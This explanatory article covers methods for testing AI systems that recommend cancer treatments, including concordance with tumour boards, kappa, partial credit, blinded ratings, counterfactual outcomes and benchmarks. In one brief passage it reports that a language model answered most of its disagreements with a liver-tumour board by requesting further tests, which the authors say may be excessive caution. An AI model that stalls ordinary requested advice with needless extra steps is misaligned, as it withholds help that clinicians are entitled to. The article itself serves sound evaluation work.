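# How to test AI systems that recommend individual cancer treatments

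## What an AI treatment recommendation claims and what would test it

In cancer care, an AI recommendation is a treatment, or a ranked list of treatments, that a computer model proposes for one patient. Some of these models are language models, the technology behind chatbots, and produce a plan from a written summary of the case. Others compute a score from a scanned biopsy slide, or rank drugs by how the tumour is likely to respond, based on its genes or living cells. A doctor still makes the decision, often with a tumour board, a meeting of specialists who agree on a treatment plan.

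Few of these systems have a formal role in that decision. In lung cancer, for instance, no AI tool had approval to determine a patient's treatment as of October 2026, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *How AI Is Shaping Decision-Making in Lung Cancer Across Disciplines* (2026). Elemento, Khozin and Sternberg (2025) found in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence for Cancer Therapeutic Decision-Making* that randomised trials of AI in oncology were exceedingly rare outside radiology. Most of the evidence therefore comes from easier tests, and a good result on one of them can be mistaken for the answer to a harder question.

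### One patient, from biopsy to treatment

Anna, an invented patient, is 61. A scan shows a tumour on the right side of her colon and several more in her liver, too many for a surgeon to remove. A needle biopsy confirms colorectal cancer, and a laboratory looks for the genetic changes that guide treatment. According to OncoDaily's summary, *ESMO 2026 Guideline* (2026), the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) recommends checking four things, ideally with results within two weeks: the RAS genes, the BRAF V600E mutation, HER2, and whether the tumour can still repair copying errors in its DNA. Anna's tumour can repair these errors and has no RAS mutations, but it carries BRAF V600E. That mutation occurs in 8–12% of metastatic colorectal cancers and is associated with a poor outlook and resistance to standard chemotherapy, according to *Encorafenib, cetuximab and chemotherapy in BRAF-mutant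 colorectal cancer* (Kopetz, Yoshino and colleagues, 2025).

Her case then goes to the tumour board. Guideline Central (2026) compares the main guidelines. For a patient like Anna, ESMO recommends FOLFOX (a three-drug chemotherapy regimen built on oxaliplatin) with encorafenib and cetuximab. Encorafenib blocks the mutant BRAF protein, but tumour cells respond by reactivating the same growth pathway through a receptor called EGFR, so she also needs cetuximab, an antibody against EGFR. ESMO also recommends a version with FOLFIRI, which uses irinotecan instead of oxaliplatin. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a US alliance of cancer centres, lists both versions as preferred and five further regimens as acceptable. The guidelines alone therefore give several defensible answers.

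Anna starts FOLFOX, encorafenib and cetuximab, with a scan every 8 to 12 weeks. An AI could have proposed a treatment at any of three points, using the biopsy slide, the case summary sent to the board, or living tumour cells in the laboratory. It could do so again if a later scan shows that the tumour has grown and she needs a different treatment.

### Three kinds of system

A language model is the obvious kind of AI to use at a tumour board. It takes in text and produces a whole treatment plan, with the implied claim that a competent board would advise the same. Farzaliyeva, Ramazanoglu and colleagues (2026) tested this claim in *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making*, using 300 patients from one cancer centre in Ankara. For each patient, they gave Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 about 3,200 tokens (word fragments)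 of clinical information and some 85,000 tokens of colorectal cancer guidelines from the US National Cancer Institute. The model returned a main recommendation, an alternative and suggestions for further investigations.

A predictive test has a much narrower purpose. The ArteraAI Prostate Test uses scanned biopsy slides and a few clinical variables to help decide whether a man having radiotherapy for intermediate-risk prostate cancer should add a few months of hormone therapy. The claim is that the extra treatment helps men with one test result but does little for men with the other. Developers of such tests need trial data because trials include similar men who did and did not receive the hormone therapy. *Cost-effectiveness of an artificial intelligence predictive model for guiding androgen deprivation therapy* notes that the validation data for this test came from the NRG/RTOG 9408 trial.

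Drug-ranking systems use the tumour's biology, in the form of a genetic profile or a set of living cells, to produce an ordered list of drugs. The claim is that a drug that works on these cells, or on cells like them, will work in the patient. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Developing and validating a drug recommendation system based on tumor microenvironment*, described each tumour by its surroundings (the other cells and signals around the cancer) and each drug by a fingerprint of its chemistry. They trained the program on one database of cancer cell lines and checked it on another before turning to patient records.

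Such ranking can work well for cells in a dish. *Engineering strategies to address immune and delivery barriers in pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* reviews a project in which researchers used 496 measured drug combinations to rank about 1.59 million untested pairs. They then tested 88 of the nominated pairs on the same line of pancreatic cancer cells, and 51 met the target for synergy. But cells in a dish have no liver or immune system, and they don't show what side effects a patient would have.

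In an organoid test, a laboratory grows miniature tumours from a patient's biopsy and exposes them to drugs. Although the test is not AI, its result is the same kind of claim as a drug-ranking program's output and needs the same kind of checking.

### How oncologists measure whether a treatment works

BREAKWATER, the trial behind Anna's treatment, compared encorafenib, cetuximab and FOLFOX with standard chemotherapy in patients whose tumours had the BRAF V600E mutation. It reported a figure for every measure relevant here.

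They first *randomised* the patients, assigning 236 to one group and 243 to the other by chance. If doctors had chosen the groups, they might have steered fitter patients towards the stronger drugs, and those patients would have lived longer whatever the drugs did. Chance tends to even out such differences, including those nobody recorded. The median age was 60 in one group and 62 in the other, and the tumour was on the right side in 62% and 60% of patients.

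The *response rate* is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. Under RECIST 1.1, the usual rules for reading scans, the sum of the measured diameters must fall by at least 30%. The BREAKWATER trial also required a second assessment at least four weeks later to confirm the response. Kopetz and colleagues counted 67 responders among the first 110 patients on the encorafenib combination (61%) and 44 among 110 on standard treatment (40%).

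Another group of 110 patients would have given a slightly different figure, so each percentage comes with a *confidence interval*. The 95% interval for the 61% figure runs from 52% to 70%. If investigators ran the same trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 intervals would contain the true rate.

*Progression-free survival* (PFS) is the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Median PFS was 12.8 months on the combination and 7.1 months on standard treatment, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's approval notice (FDA, 2026). All later BREAKWATER results here come from the same notice. *Overall survival* (OS) is the time from randomisation until death from any cause, as defined in the FDA's draft guidance for drug companies, *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials* (2025). Median OS was 30.3 months on the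 combination and 15.1 months on standard treatment.

A *hazard ratio* (HR) compares the rates at which events happen in two groups. For PFS it was 0.53. If 10 of every 100 patients on standard treatment whose disease has not yet worsened get worse or die in a given month, about 5 of every 100 such patients on the combination would. The ratio does not mean that any one patient gets 47% more time.

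The hazard ratio for overall survival was 0.49, with an interval from 0.38 to 0.63. An earlier analysis, after 112 deaths, had given 0.47, but its interval, adjusted for repeated looks at the data, ran from 0.17 to 1.32. That range includes 1, which means no difference. The additional deaths barely changed the estimate but made it more certain.

Measuring survival takes years, so regulators often accept a *surrogate endpoint*, an earlier measure that stands in for it. According to *Targeting the KRAS Oncogene for Patients with Metastatic Colorectal Cancer*, BREAKWATER's 61% response rate led to the FDA's accelerated approval of the combination on 20 December 2024. Later survival results supported that decision. But the FDA draft describes other drugs that acted against tumours while doing patients more harm than good. Only one of 15 FDA analyses found a strong link between a surrogate and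 survival across trials, according to *Clinical endpoints in trials of metastasis-directed therapy in oligometastatic cancer*. A model that accurately predicts tumour shrinkage may therefore still fail to predict survival.

### The outcome nobody sees

Anna's outcome alone can't show whether the recommendation was right. If her tumours shrink, she may be one of the about 40 in 100 such patients who would also respond to standard treatment. If her tumours grow, they might have grown faster on the alternative.

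Let Y₁ be the months Anna would live on the encorafenib combination and Y₀ the months she would live on standard chemotherapy. Her benefit is Y₁ − Y₀. She can take only one of the two as her first treatment, so her doctors will observe Y₁ and never Y₀. More data about Anna will not reveal Y₀, because she will not have started with chemotherapy.

Trying both treatments on the same patient in turn is a limited test of which works better. In *Personalized Oncology* (2025), researchers tried to estimate treatment effects from a single patient's records and concluded that comparing treatment periods does not by itself establish a causal effect. They wanted frequent measurements, clearly separated treatment periods and explicit assumptions about what causes what. Even when these requirements are met, the tumour will have changed by the time the patient receives the second drug, and survival time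 can be measured only once per patient.

Another idea is to simulate the missing outcome with a "digital twin", a computer model of the patient. Villa, Eadie and colleagues (2026) judged in *AI-based augmentation of oncology clinical trials* that such tools still had limited prospective validation. Checking one model's recommendation against another model's prediction is also somewhat circular.

That leaves groups. Randomisation makes two groups alike on average, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the average of Y₁ − Y₀ even though nobody has seen that difference in a single patient. How much does this say about individuals? Less than one might hope. Take BREAKWATER's response rates as exact, 61 and 40 per 100, and consider two populations that would both produce them:

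| Patients per 100 who would respond to | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| either treatment | 40 | 1 |
| the encorafenib combination only | 21 | 60 |
| standard treatment only | 0 | 39 |
| neither | 39 | 0 |

The trial's totals are identical for both populations. In population A, nobody loses a response by taking the new combination, so there are no patients for a model to pick out for standard treatment. In population B, a model that could pick out the 39 would be extremely valuable.

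Researchers can distinguish the two cases by testing a model's labels on groups of patients. The model flags the patients it expects to do better on standard treatment, and researchers compare the two randomised arms among those patients only. If the flags are correct in population B, the flagged patients given standard treatment will do better than those given the other treatment, whereas in population A this could happen only by luck, whichever patients the model flagged. The comparison tests the model's labels across many patients and cannot show whether its advice to Anna was right.

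Hospital records are far more plentiful than trial data, but doctors chose the treatments in them partly for reasons that also affect survival, such as how frail a patient looked. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) sets out a framework for learning treatment recommendations from such records. The framework assumes that no method will estimate the true effect correctly for every patient, and it lets the model withhold a recommendation when the best treatment is highly uncertain.

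### Four claims that need four tests

When a company tells a hospital that its AI system works, it could mean that the system's advice matches accepted practice, that the system predicts how patients will fare, that it predicts who will benefit from a treatment, or that patients do better when doctors use it.

Accepted practice is the easiest to check. Farzaliyeva and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5's output with what the tumour board had decided and found the same broad category of treatment in 85.0% of cases. Two senior board members, who did not know which model had produced which advice, rated 83.7% of its recommendations safe. This is useful for catching dangerous advice, but the categories were coarse: both arms of BREAKWATER would presumably count as "palliative chemotherapy", and median survival differed twofold between them. (The two reviewers did look at the detailed regimens, and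 rated 81.7% of the recommendations fully concordant.)

A board's decision is not always the only right one. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* reports 60–70% agreement but notes that expert boards also vary.

Accepted practice can also be wrong. While BREAKWATER was enrolling, standard chemotherapy was accepted practice for untreated patients like Anna. A model that matched accepted practice perfectly would have recommended chemotherapy, the arm with the shorter median survival, at 15.1 months.

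Researchers test whether a system predicts outcomes by comparing its forecasts with what happened to patients whose data was not used to build it. In *HIBRID*, a model that scores slides of colorectal tumours sorted 1,404 such patients into high-risk and low-risk groups, and the high-risk group's rate of recurrence or death was 2.31 times that of the low-risk group. This result can help a doctor identify patients at higher risk, but it doesn't show which treatment they should receive.

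*Patient-Derived Organoids Predict Treatment Response in Metastatic Colorectal Cancer* (Smabers, Wensink and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a treatment choice, because the laboratory tested the drugs each patient was taking on that patient's organoids. For 5-fluorouracil with oxaliplatin, about 78% of patients with sensitive organoids responded, and about 80% of those with resistant organoids did not. These figures come from an interim analysis of 42 organoid lines, out of 107 that grew from 205 biopsies. Every patient received standard care, so the study cannot show whether patients with resistant organoids would have done better on another treatment.

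Predicting benefit means predicting the difference a treatment makes to a patient's outcome. Mihaela Aldea, an oncologist at Gustave Roussy in France, told a 2026 lung cancer conference that the evidence should ideally be a randomised trial with at least two arms that shows a treatment interaction, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. An interaction means that the treatment's effect differs between patients with different test scores. A score can forecast survival very well without showing any interaction.

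Regulators distinguish prognostic claims from predictive ones, and the same company's products can carry different claims in different places. The FDA classed ArteraAI Prostate as software for cancer prognosis. In the European Union, Artera describes its prostate assay as both prognostic and predictive, and says it can help determine whether a patient is likely to benefit from hormone therapy. A hospital that buys such a test should check which claim the authorisation covers.

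The last claim, that patients do better when doctors use the system, depends on people as well as on the model. An Australian trial is following men who take the ArteraAI test before deciding on hormone therapy. Its protocol, *A multicentre implementation trial of an Artificial Intelligence-driven biomarker*, says nobody had yet measured the test's real-world usefulness prospectively. *Artificial Intelligence impact on decision-making regarding short-term ADT with prostate radiotherapy* reports that the result changed 27.5% of final decisions among the first 200 men, mostly towards omitting hormone therapy. It will take years of follow-up to learn whether those changes spared men needless side effects or meant that some missed a cure.

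An accurate prediction can also arrive too late. *Clinical Translation of Patient‐Derived Organoids* describes an organoid-guided trial that enrolled 90 people with metastatic colorectal cancer, most of whom had run out of standard options. The laboratory completed a drug screen for 44, and 34 started the treatment it indicated, a median of 52 days after enrolment. Ten deteriorated or died before they could start. Seventeen of the 34 were free of progression two months later, which met the trial's target. However, the trial had no control group, and the 34 were patients who had stayed well enough to start treatment.

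It makes sense to start testing on patient records, where a bad recommendation harms nobody, and end with trials that change care. Not every system needs every step. A predictive test may be designed to depart from accepted practice, so low concordance with that practice does not necessarily count against it. A language model that only relays guidelines is not presented as predicting benefit, but the last row still applies if a hospital lets it influence treatment.

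| Order | Claim | Test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The advice matches accepted practice | Compare with guidelines or tumour boards; have specialists rate its safety | Whether accepted practice is best for these patients |
| 2 | It predicts outcome | Compare forecasts with results in a held-out cohort, then at other hospitals | Whether another treatment would have done better |
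| 3 | It predicts benefit | Look for a treatment interaction in randomised trial data | Whether doctors will follow the advice, and in time |
| 4 | Using it improves outcomes | Run it silently on current patients, then randomise care with and without it | Whether the gain holds elsewhere and after updates |

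## Choosing the reference answer: guidelines, tumour boards or outcomes

To score an AI recommendation, a tester needs a reference answer to compare it with. For Anna, the guidelines allow more than one regimen. Her tumour board picked one, and a board at another hospital might have picked another. A model that proposed the version with FOLFIRI would be scored right against either guideline but wrong against her board's decision.

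| Reference answer | What agreement with it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline | The advice is one of the standard options | It often allows several answers, says little about unusual patients and goes out of date |
| One tumour board | These specialists would do the same | The board's habits and mistakes become the correct answer |
| Several boards | The model differs from the boards no more than they differ from one another | The boards may share a mistake |
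| Expert ratings | Specialists find the advice sound, even where it departs from the board's | Raters disagree, and may reward an answer for looking thorough |
| Patient outcome | How patients fared on the treatment they received | Nobody sees how they would have fared on another one |

### A better model can lose marks

Many published tests use the decision of a single tumour board as the reference answer. This is convenient because the decision is already in the hospital's records, and it came from people who had discussed the patient. But a model then scores well for repeating the board's errors and loses marks for improving on its decision.

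Suppose somebody knew the best treatment for each of 100 patients, and the board had chosen it for 80 of them. Model A gets the same 80 right, corrects 10 of the board's mistakes and repeats the other 10. Model B repeats all 20 mistakes and adds 10 of its own. Both models agree with the board on 90 patients, a concordance of 90%, but model A is right for 90 patients and model B for 70.

Nobody has a list of the best treatments for real cases, but researchers can at least check a tumour board's recommendations against guidelines. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026) scored ChatGPT and one German hospital's tumour board against German guidelines for 30 patients who had had surgery for pancreatic, stomach or bowel cancer. ChatGPT and the board each fully matched the guidelines in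 21 cases, but only 17 of those cases were the same. In four cases only ChatGPT matched fully, in four only the board did, and in five neither did. If the board had been the sole reference, the four cases in which only ChatGPT fully matched the guidelines would have counted as ChatGPT's errors.

ChatGPT may still have been wrong in those four, because the board may have known that a patient was too frail for the standard treatment, whereas ChatGPT was given only a written summary. The researchers had no count of other illnesses for 21 of the 30 patients.

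The guideline answer also depended partly on judgement. One surgical oncologist wrote down what the guideline recommended for each patient, but for bowel cancer the guideline often allows either chemotherapy or watchful follow-up. ChatGPT matched the reference in five of the 10 bowel cancer cases and in eight of 10 for each of the other cancers. Across all its repeated answers, the most common major deviation was recommending treatment after surgery where the guideline left it optional (6 of 14). If a guideline permits two answers and the tester accepts only one, the score depends partly on which answer the tester prefers.

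Guidelines also change, so it is good practice to use the version in force on the day the board met, as Krollmann and colleagues did. Otherwise a new model can lose marks for recommending a drug that the board could not have prescribed.

### Partial credit

A recommendation can be partly right, for example when it has the correct drugs in the wrong order. Testers therefore often give partial credit, and the rules for doing so can change the main result considerably.

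ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* reports that a hospital in Hyderabad, India, submitted 106 cases from 21 tumour sites to its tumour board and, in parallel, to ChatGPT (GPT-4 or GPT-5). The researchers scored agreement on a three-point scale with a maximum of 2. On the main question in each case, ChatGPT agreed fully with the board in 54.7% of cases, partly in 33% and not at all in 12.3%. These percentages correspond to 58, 35 and 13 cases. Counting a partial match as one point, the mean score is (58 × 2 + 35 × 1) / 106 = 1.42, or 71% of the maximum.

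The mean doesn't show how bad the misses were. A model that fully matched the board in 75 cases and failed outright in the other 31 would also score 1.42, but relying on it would be much more dangerous. Testers should always report the three counts as well as the mean.

The Hyderabad scores also varied with the type of decision. Mean agreement was highest for the aim of treatment, such as cure or symptom relief, at 1.74. It was 1.68 for radiotherapy, 1.55 for surgery and 1.40 for systemic therapy (drugs that act throughout the body). Choosing between Anna's regimens is a systemic therapy decision, so the overall score would overstate the performance of a model intended for patients like her.

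Among the 35 partial matches, the assessors preferred ChatGPT's recommendation in 21 and the board's in 14. This supports the view that disagreement with a board is not always an error. But it is weak evidence that ChatGPT was better, since 35 coin tosses would often split at least that unevenly.

*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence as a Decision-Support Tool in Urological Tumor Boards* sorted ChatGPT-4o's answers for 98 patients into four groups: 55 fully matched the board's recommendation, 23 were correct but incomplete, 18 mixed accurate advice with errors, and two were completely discordant. ChatGPT-4o agreed with the board in 56% of cases if only full matches count, 80% if incomplete answers also count, and 98% if partly wrong answers are included too.

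### Watson for Oncology

Researchers judged IBM's Watson for Oncology, a treatment-advice system that predates today's language models, by a very generous standard. Farzaliyeva and colleagues describe two studies of it in colorectal cancer. One measured its agreement with blinded experts in 99 patients, and the other compared its advice with a tumour board's decisions in about 250. Both reported high concordance, particularly for standard stage II and III disease. But Watson sorted treatments into groups, and the researchers counted a match if the board's choice appeared under either "recommended" or "for consideration".

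Under this rule, a system could list the US guideline's two preferred regimens for Anna as "recommended" and its five acceptable ones as "for consideration". It would then match the board whichever of the seven the board chose, without having helped it to choose. High concordance under this rule shows that a system can list the accepted treatments, but not whether it ranks them well, helps doctors make better decisions or helps their patients live longer.

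Language models can also score better by listing several treatments, since any one of them might match the reference answer. Schmutz, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0*, compared ChatGPT with a molecular tumour board on 20 cases. ChatGPT gave a median of three treatment recommendations per case and the board gave one. A tester can ask the model for a first choice, then report how often it matched the board's decision separately from how often that decision appeared anywhere on the list.

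### Cohen's kappa

Two parties can agree often simply because one treatment is very common. Cohen's kappa (κ) adjusts for this. Let pₒ be the share of patients on whom the model and the board agree. Let pₑ be the share on whom they would agree by chance, given how often each of them picks each treatment. Then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

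If the board sends 90 of 100 patients for chemotherapy and 10 for surgery, a model that always recommends chemotherapy agrees with the board on 90 patients, so pₒ is 0.90. pₑ is the sum, over the treatments, of the board's frequency multiplied by the model's. This is 0.90 × 1 for chemotherapy plus 0.10 × 0 for surgery, which is also 0.90. The model therefore has 90% concordance but a kappa of 0, because it recommends the same treatment for every patient.

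Another model recommends surgery for 10 patients, six of whom are among the board's 10. It disagrees with the board on eight patients, so its concordance is 92%, barely higher than before. With pₑ at 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82, kappa is 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.56. Kappa is higher for this model because it identifies some of the patients who need something different.

Kappa depends on the mix of patients, so values from two hospitals are hard to compare. In *Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy*, ChatGPT-4 judged whether patients with brain and other nervous system tumours should have radiotherapy. It agreed with the tumour board in 76% of 101 cases and with the guideline in 76.7% of the 61 simplest ones. The percentages are almost the same, but kappa was 0.61 for the tumour board and 0.42 for the guideline.

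When answers have a natural order, such as ratings from 1 to 4, researchers can use a *weighted* kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. Treatments mostly have no such order. Surgery, for example, is no nearer to chemotherapy than to surveillance. Farzaliyeva and colleagues report a weighted kappa for six treatment categories, which readers would need to know the weights to interpret.

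Kappa is also worth checking against the raw agreement. Krollmann and colleagues give a kappa of 0.80 for pancreatic cancer, where ChatGPT matched the guideline in eight of 10 cases. They argue that with so many possible treatments, chance agreement was close to zero. If so, their kappa is just the raw agreement, with no correction for matches that occur because some treatments are common. An ordinary kappa also counts all disagreements equally, whether the model chose a slightly worse drug or one that could kill the patient.

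### Why results differ between studies

*Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* (Palzer, Genchev and colleagues, 2026) compared two models with 100 decisions by a tumour board in Aachen, Germany. Half the patients had bile duct cancer and half had hepatocellular carcinoma, which starts in the liver's own cells. The table shows these results beside the colorectal cancer results from Ankara, where Farzaliyeva and colleagues also tested MedGemma, Google's medical language model.

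| Study | Cancer | Model | Agreement with board | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palzer and colleagues | Bile duct | ChatGPT (GPT-5.4) | 80% | 0.688 |
| | | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 0.425 |
| | Hepatocellular | ChatGPT (GPT-5.4) | 66% | 0.604 |
| | | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 0.314 |
| Farzaliyeva and colleagues | Colorectal | Gemini 2.5, with guidelines | 85.0% | 0.792 |
| | | MedGemma 27B, without guidelines | 70.3–73.5% | 0.566–0.610 |

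In 19 of its 22 disagreements with the board over bile duct cancer, Claude recommended more tests before choosing a treatment. Some of those recommendations may have been reasonable, since 38% of these patients had no tissue sample confirming the diagnosis. The researchers compared the answers with the board's decisions but did not rate the answers' quality. The 56% could therefore reflect excessive caution, reasonable caution or both, and it does not establish that Claude is worse than ChatGPT at recommending treatment for liver tumours. The researchers also ran the models in default mode, without the extended reasoning that users can switch on.

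In the colorectal comparison, Gemini had the full text of a guideline and MedGemma did not, because the team's computers couldn't handle such a long input. The gap in their performance may be due as much to the guideline as to the model.

ChatGPT's agreement was 14 percentage points lower for hepatocellular carcinoma than for bile duct cancer, but its kappa was only about 0.08 lower. Hepatocellular carcinoma has more possible treatments, including transplantation and procedures that destroy the tumour in place, so fewer matches occur by chance. Part of the drop in raw agreement is therefore a poor measure of how well the model handles the disease.

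The board made its decisions in 2022 and 2023, but the models date from 2026, so some disagreements may simply reflect newer evidence. Palzer and colleagues also gave each case to each model only once, and did so in one long chat, so earlier patients could have influenced the advice for later ones.

A concordance rate from a single run is only one of a range of possible results, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. Krollmann and colleagues ran each case three times under each of three sets of guidelines, and all three answers agreed in only 61 of the 90 combinations of case and guidelines. *Accuracy and reproducibility of ChatGPT responses* (2025) compared ChatGPT-4.0 with a panel of breast cancer experts on 362 patients and found worse repeatability. Only 39% of the model's responses were similar from one run to the next, and only 46% of its output agreed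 entirely with the experts.

### Measuring the boards against each other

Whether 80% agreement is good depends on how often two groups of specialists would agree with each other. In the neuro-oncology study, an independent radiation oncologist agreed with the board in 90% of cases, and ChatGPT-4 agreed in 76%. ChatGPT-4 should therefore be compared with the specialist's 90% rather than with 100%, which gives a gap of 14 percentage points.

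BEACON, a study sponsored by the Paris public hospital group, includes this comparison. It uses 100 invented cases, 20 each for breast, lung, urological, digestive and gynaecological cancers, according to the registry entry updated on 7 October 2026, as reproduced in Tundra Space's *Benchmarking Large Language Models Against Tumour Boards for Oncology Treatment Recommendations*. Two independent tumour boards consider each case during a meeting, and the platform hides the case until then. Six language models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, receive the same information. Each model answers every case five times in separate sessions, without web access, and once more at a setting that reduces randomness if the provider allows it.

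The scoring has three steps:

1. The researchers divide every recommendation, human or AI, into five parts: the aim of treatment, surgery, radiotherapy, systemic therapy, and further tests.
2. For each part, a program compares two recommendations. It gives 2 points if they select the same options, 1 if they share at least one option and 0 if they share none.
3. The program applies this rule to each model against each board, and then to the two boards against each other.

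If the two boards average 1.5 out of 2 against each other, a model that averages 1.5 against each board agrees with them as much as they agree with each other, even though it gets only 75% of the available points. A model that averages 1.1 differs from the boards more than they differ from each other. A model that averages 1.7 agrees with each board more than the boards agree with each other, but that doesn't make its advice better than theirs.

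When the boards choose different options for part of a case, BEACON labels that part "equipoise", meaning that informed specialists are divided. An independent panel then judges these and all other disagreements without knowing which recommendations came from a board and which from a model. The study's other main measure is the share of recommendations that could cause serious harm, because a model can have high average agreement and still make a few dangerous mistakes.

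Anyone citing BEACON should check which version they have. TrialX's *Benchmarking Large Language Models Against Tumour Boards for Oncology Treatment Recommendations* describes the earlier version, which has five models instead of six. It compares them with the two boards' consensus, backed by a fixed table of guideline options, and its main result is a weighted kappa. Under the current rules, no board helps write the reference answers used to score it. The current entry lists eight boards, although two for each of five cancer groups would make 10, so some boards may cover more than one group.

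BEACON should finish in March 2027. Its invented cases give everyone identical information but are tidier than real records. All five listed hospitals belong to the same group, so their boards may share local habits, and if both boards make the same mistake, it becomes the reference answer.

Before a hospital tests a model on its past cases, it can send some of those cases to a tumour board elsewhere and see how often the two boards agree. If they agree on 75%, the hospital shouldn't expect the model to match its own board on 95%, and a model that did would probably be reproducing that board's habits.

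### Blinded expert ratings

Specialists can judge each recommendation without being told where it came from, so the tester doesn't have to fix the answer in advance. A good recommendation can then get full marks even if no tumour board proposed it.

Zhai, Bar and colleagues (2025), in *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology*, did this for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. They put 50 clinical scenarios to five AI systems and gave the answers to three specialists, after removing names and distinctive formatting. The specialists rated accuracy, relevance and comprehensiveness from 1 to 4. They also noted whether each answer contained invented information and whether a doctor could use the answer without editing.

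HopeAI, a system that searches and combines published trial results, did best. The specialists rated 82.0% of its answers mostly or completely accurate, compared with 64.7% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 48.0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These are all 2024 systems, so the ranking is now of little use. The gap between accuracy and usability remains more relevant. Only 25.3% of HopeAI's answers were ready to use without editing according to the paper's text, or 33% according to its results table.

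The specialists did not agree very well. Their average kappa for accuracy was 0.71 on the answers of Myelo, a myeloma chatbot, but just 0.04 on those of HopeAI, the top-rated system. Zhai and colleagues attribute the low agreement on HopeAI to its high scores, because when nearly all ratings are 3 or 4, small differences in strictness have a large effect on kappa. Kappa statistics do have this weakness, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the specialists' accuracy ratings for HopeAI were more than one point apart on 16 of the 50 scenarios, more than for any other system.

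Another reason for caution is that the corresponding author works for the company that makes HopeAI, according to the affiliations Zhai and colleagues list. Blinding keeps that interest from influencing the ratings, but not the choice of scenarios or competitors. The paper also dates all the answers to June 2024, yet gives o1-preview's release date as 12 September 2024. The date matters because the specialists judged the answers by the evidence and approvals of June 2024. They faulted two systems for recommending a drug combination whose US approval was still pending, a criticism that would no longer apply once the combination was approved.

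Ratings can also make a model look better than a tumour board. In *Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making* (2026), two oncologists from other hospitals graded a Croatian board's decisions on 100 patients and two models' advice on the same cases. In the first 50 cases, GPT-5-Thinking averaged 4.90 out of 5 and the board 4.14. In the next 50, when the board knew about the comparison, the averages were 4.79 and 4.34.

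But these numbers measure different things. The model's grade was the average of separate marks for imaging, pathology and treatment, while the board received one overall mark. On treatment alone, GPT-5-Thinking averaged 4.46 in the second group of cases, barely above the board's overall 4.34. Before they discussed their scores, the two oncologists gave the board's decision the same grade in only 30.7% of cases. The researchers acknowledge that a model's checklist-style answer may score well on such scales. The graders may also have recognised the model's answers by their style and length.

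ChatGPT-4o, an older model, did worse on a different set of patients. In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence (ChatGPT-4o) in Supporting Tumor Board Decisions*, two raters compared its plans for 102 patients with those of a hospital's own tumour board. Both raters favoured the board overall. One scored the board's plan higher in 36 cases, and the other in 34.

### Outcomes as the reference

Patient outcomes can't fully settle disagreements between experts, because they only show what happened under the treatment each patient received. Palzer and colleagues looked up what happened to four patients with bile duct cancer whose board chose surgery when ChatGPT had advised against it or recommended more tests first. Surgeons removed the whole tumour from two of them, and both were still alive at the last follow-up. In the other two, the surgeons found during the operation that they could not remove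 the tumour, and both patients later died. The outcomes make the board's decision look right in only the first two cases, but nobody knows how any of the four would have done on ChatGPT's plan.

A worthless model can look good when a study compares survival between patients whose treatment matched the model's advice and patients whose treatment did not, even if the study is large. Krollmann and colleagues found that ChatGPT matched the guideline in all 10 patients with stage I cancer and in neither of the two with stage IV. If agreement with doctors follows the same pattern, the matched group will contain a larger share of early cancers and will live longer, even if the model's advice is useless.

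## Building and reading an oncology benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of cases with reference answers and a scoring method, so anyone can test a new model on it and compare the result with those of older models. Three large oncology benchmarks appeared between August and October 2026, and the main figure reported for each was discouraging.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, introduced the Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark (ODBB). On 42.1% of its 2,005 items, none of the nine models tested gave a correct answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, built NPC-RubricBench from the records of people with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer that starts behind the nose. Most of their 30 models did well at diagnosis, but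 all did much worse at staging (working out how far the cancer has spread). Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTumorBoard*, transcribed tumour board meetings from YouTube. The best models averaged 2.78 out of 5 for matching the board's conclusion.

How much these figures reveal about the models depends on choices the researchers made while building the tests.

| | ODBB | NPC-RubricBench | OpenTumorBoard |
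|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,586 guideline questions and 419 published colorectal cancer cases | 405 patients from two hospitals in Guangzhou, at 941 decision points | 611 cases from 219 meetings, of which 184 form the test set |
| Reference answer | The guideline's next step, or the treatment in the case report | 17,688 patient-specific criteria | The board's conclusion |
| Scorer | A program with fixed rules | A language model, GPT-OSS-120B | A language model, Qwen3.8-27B |
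| Models tested | 9 | 30 | 14 |

### Choosing the cases

Benchmark builders can produce questions from guidelines with little work. The ODBB team used a language model to draft decision trees from 69 sets of National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN) guidelines, then used ordinary code to turn the branches into questions. The team can repeat this whenever a guideline changes. But each question describes the patient only by a short list of facts from one branch of the tree, which is much tidier than a real patient record.

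ODBB's other 419 items come from published case reports of real patients with colorectal cancer. Doctors seldom publish a case in which the standard treatment worked as expected, and the reference answer is whatever treatment the patient received, so a model can lose marks for recommending the standard one.

NPC-RubricBench uses hospital records. The team started with 9,153 patients and kept 405, deliberately including some less common situations. The mix of patients therefore differs from a clinic's, so the error rates don't show how often a model would fail there.

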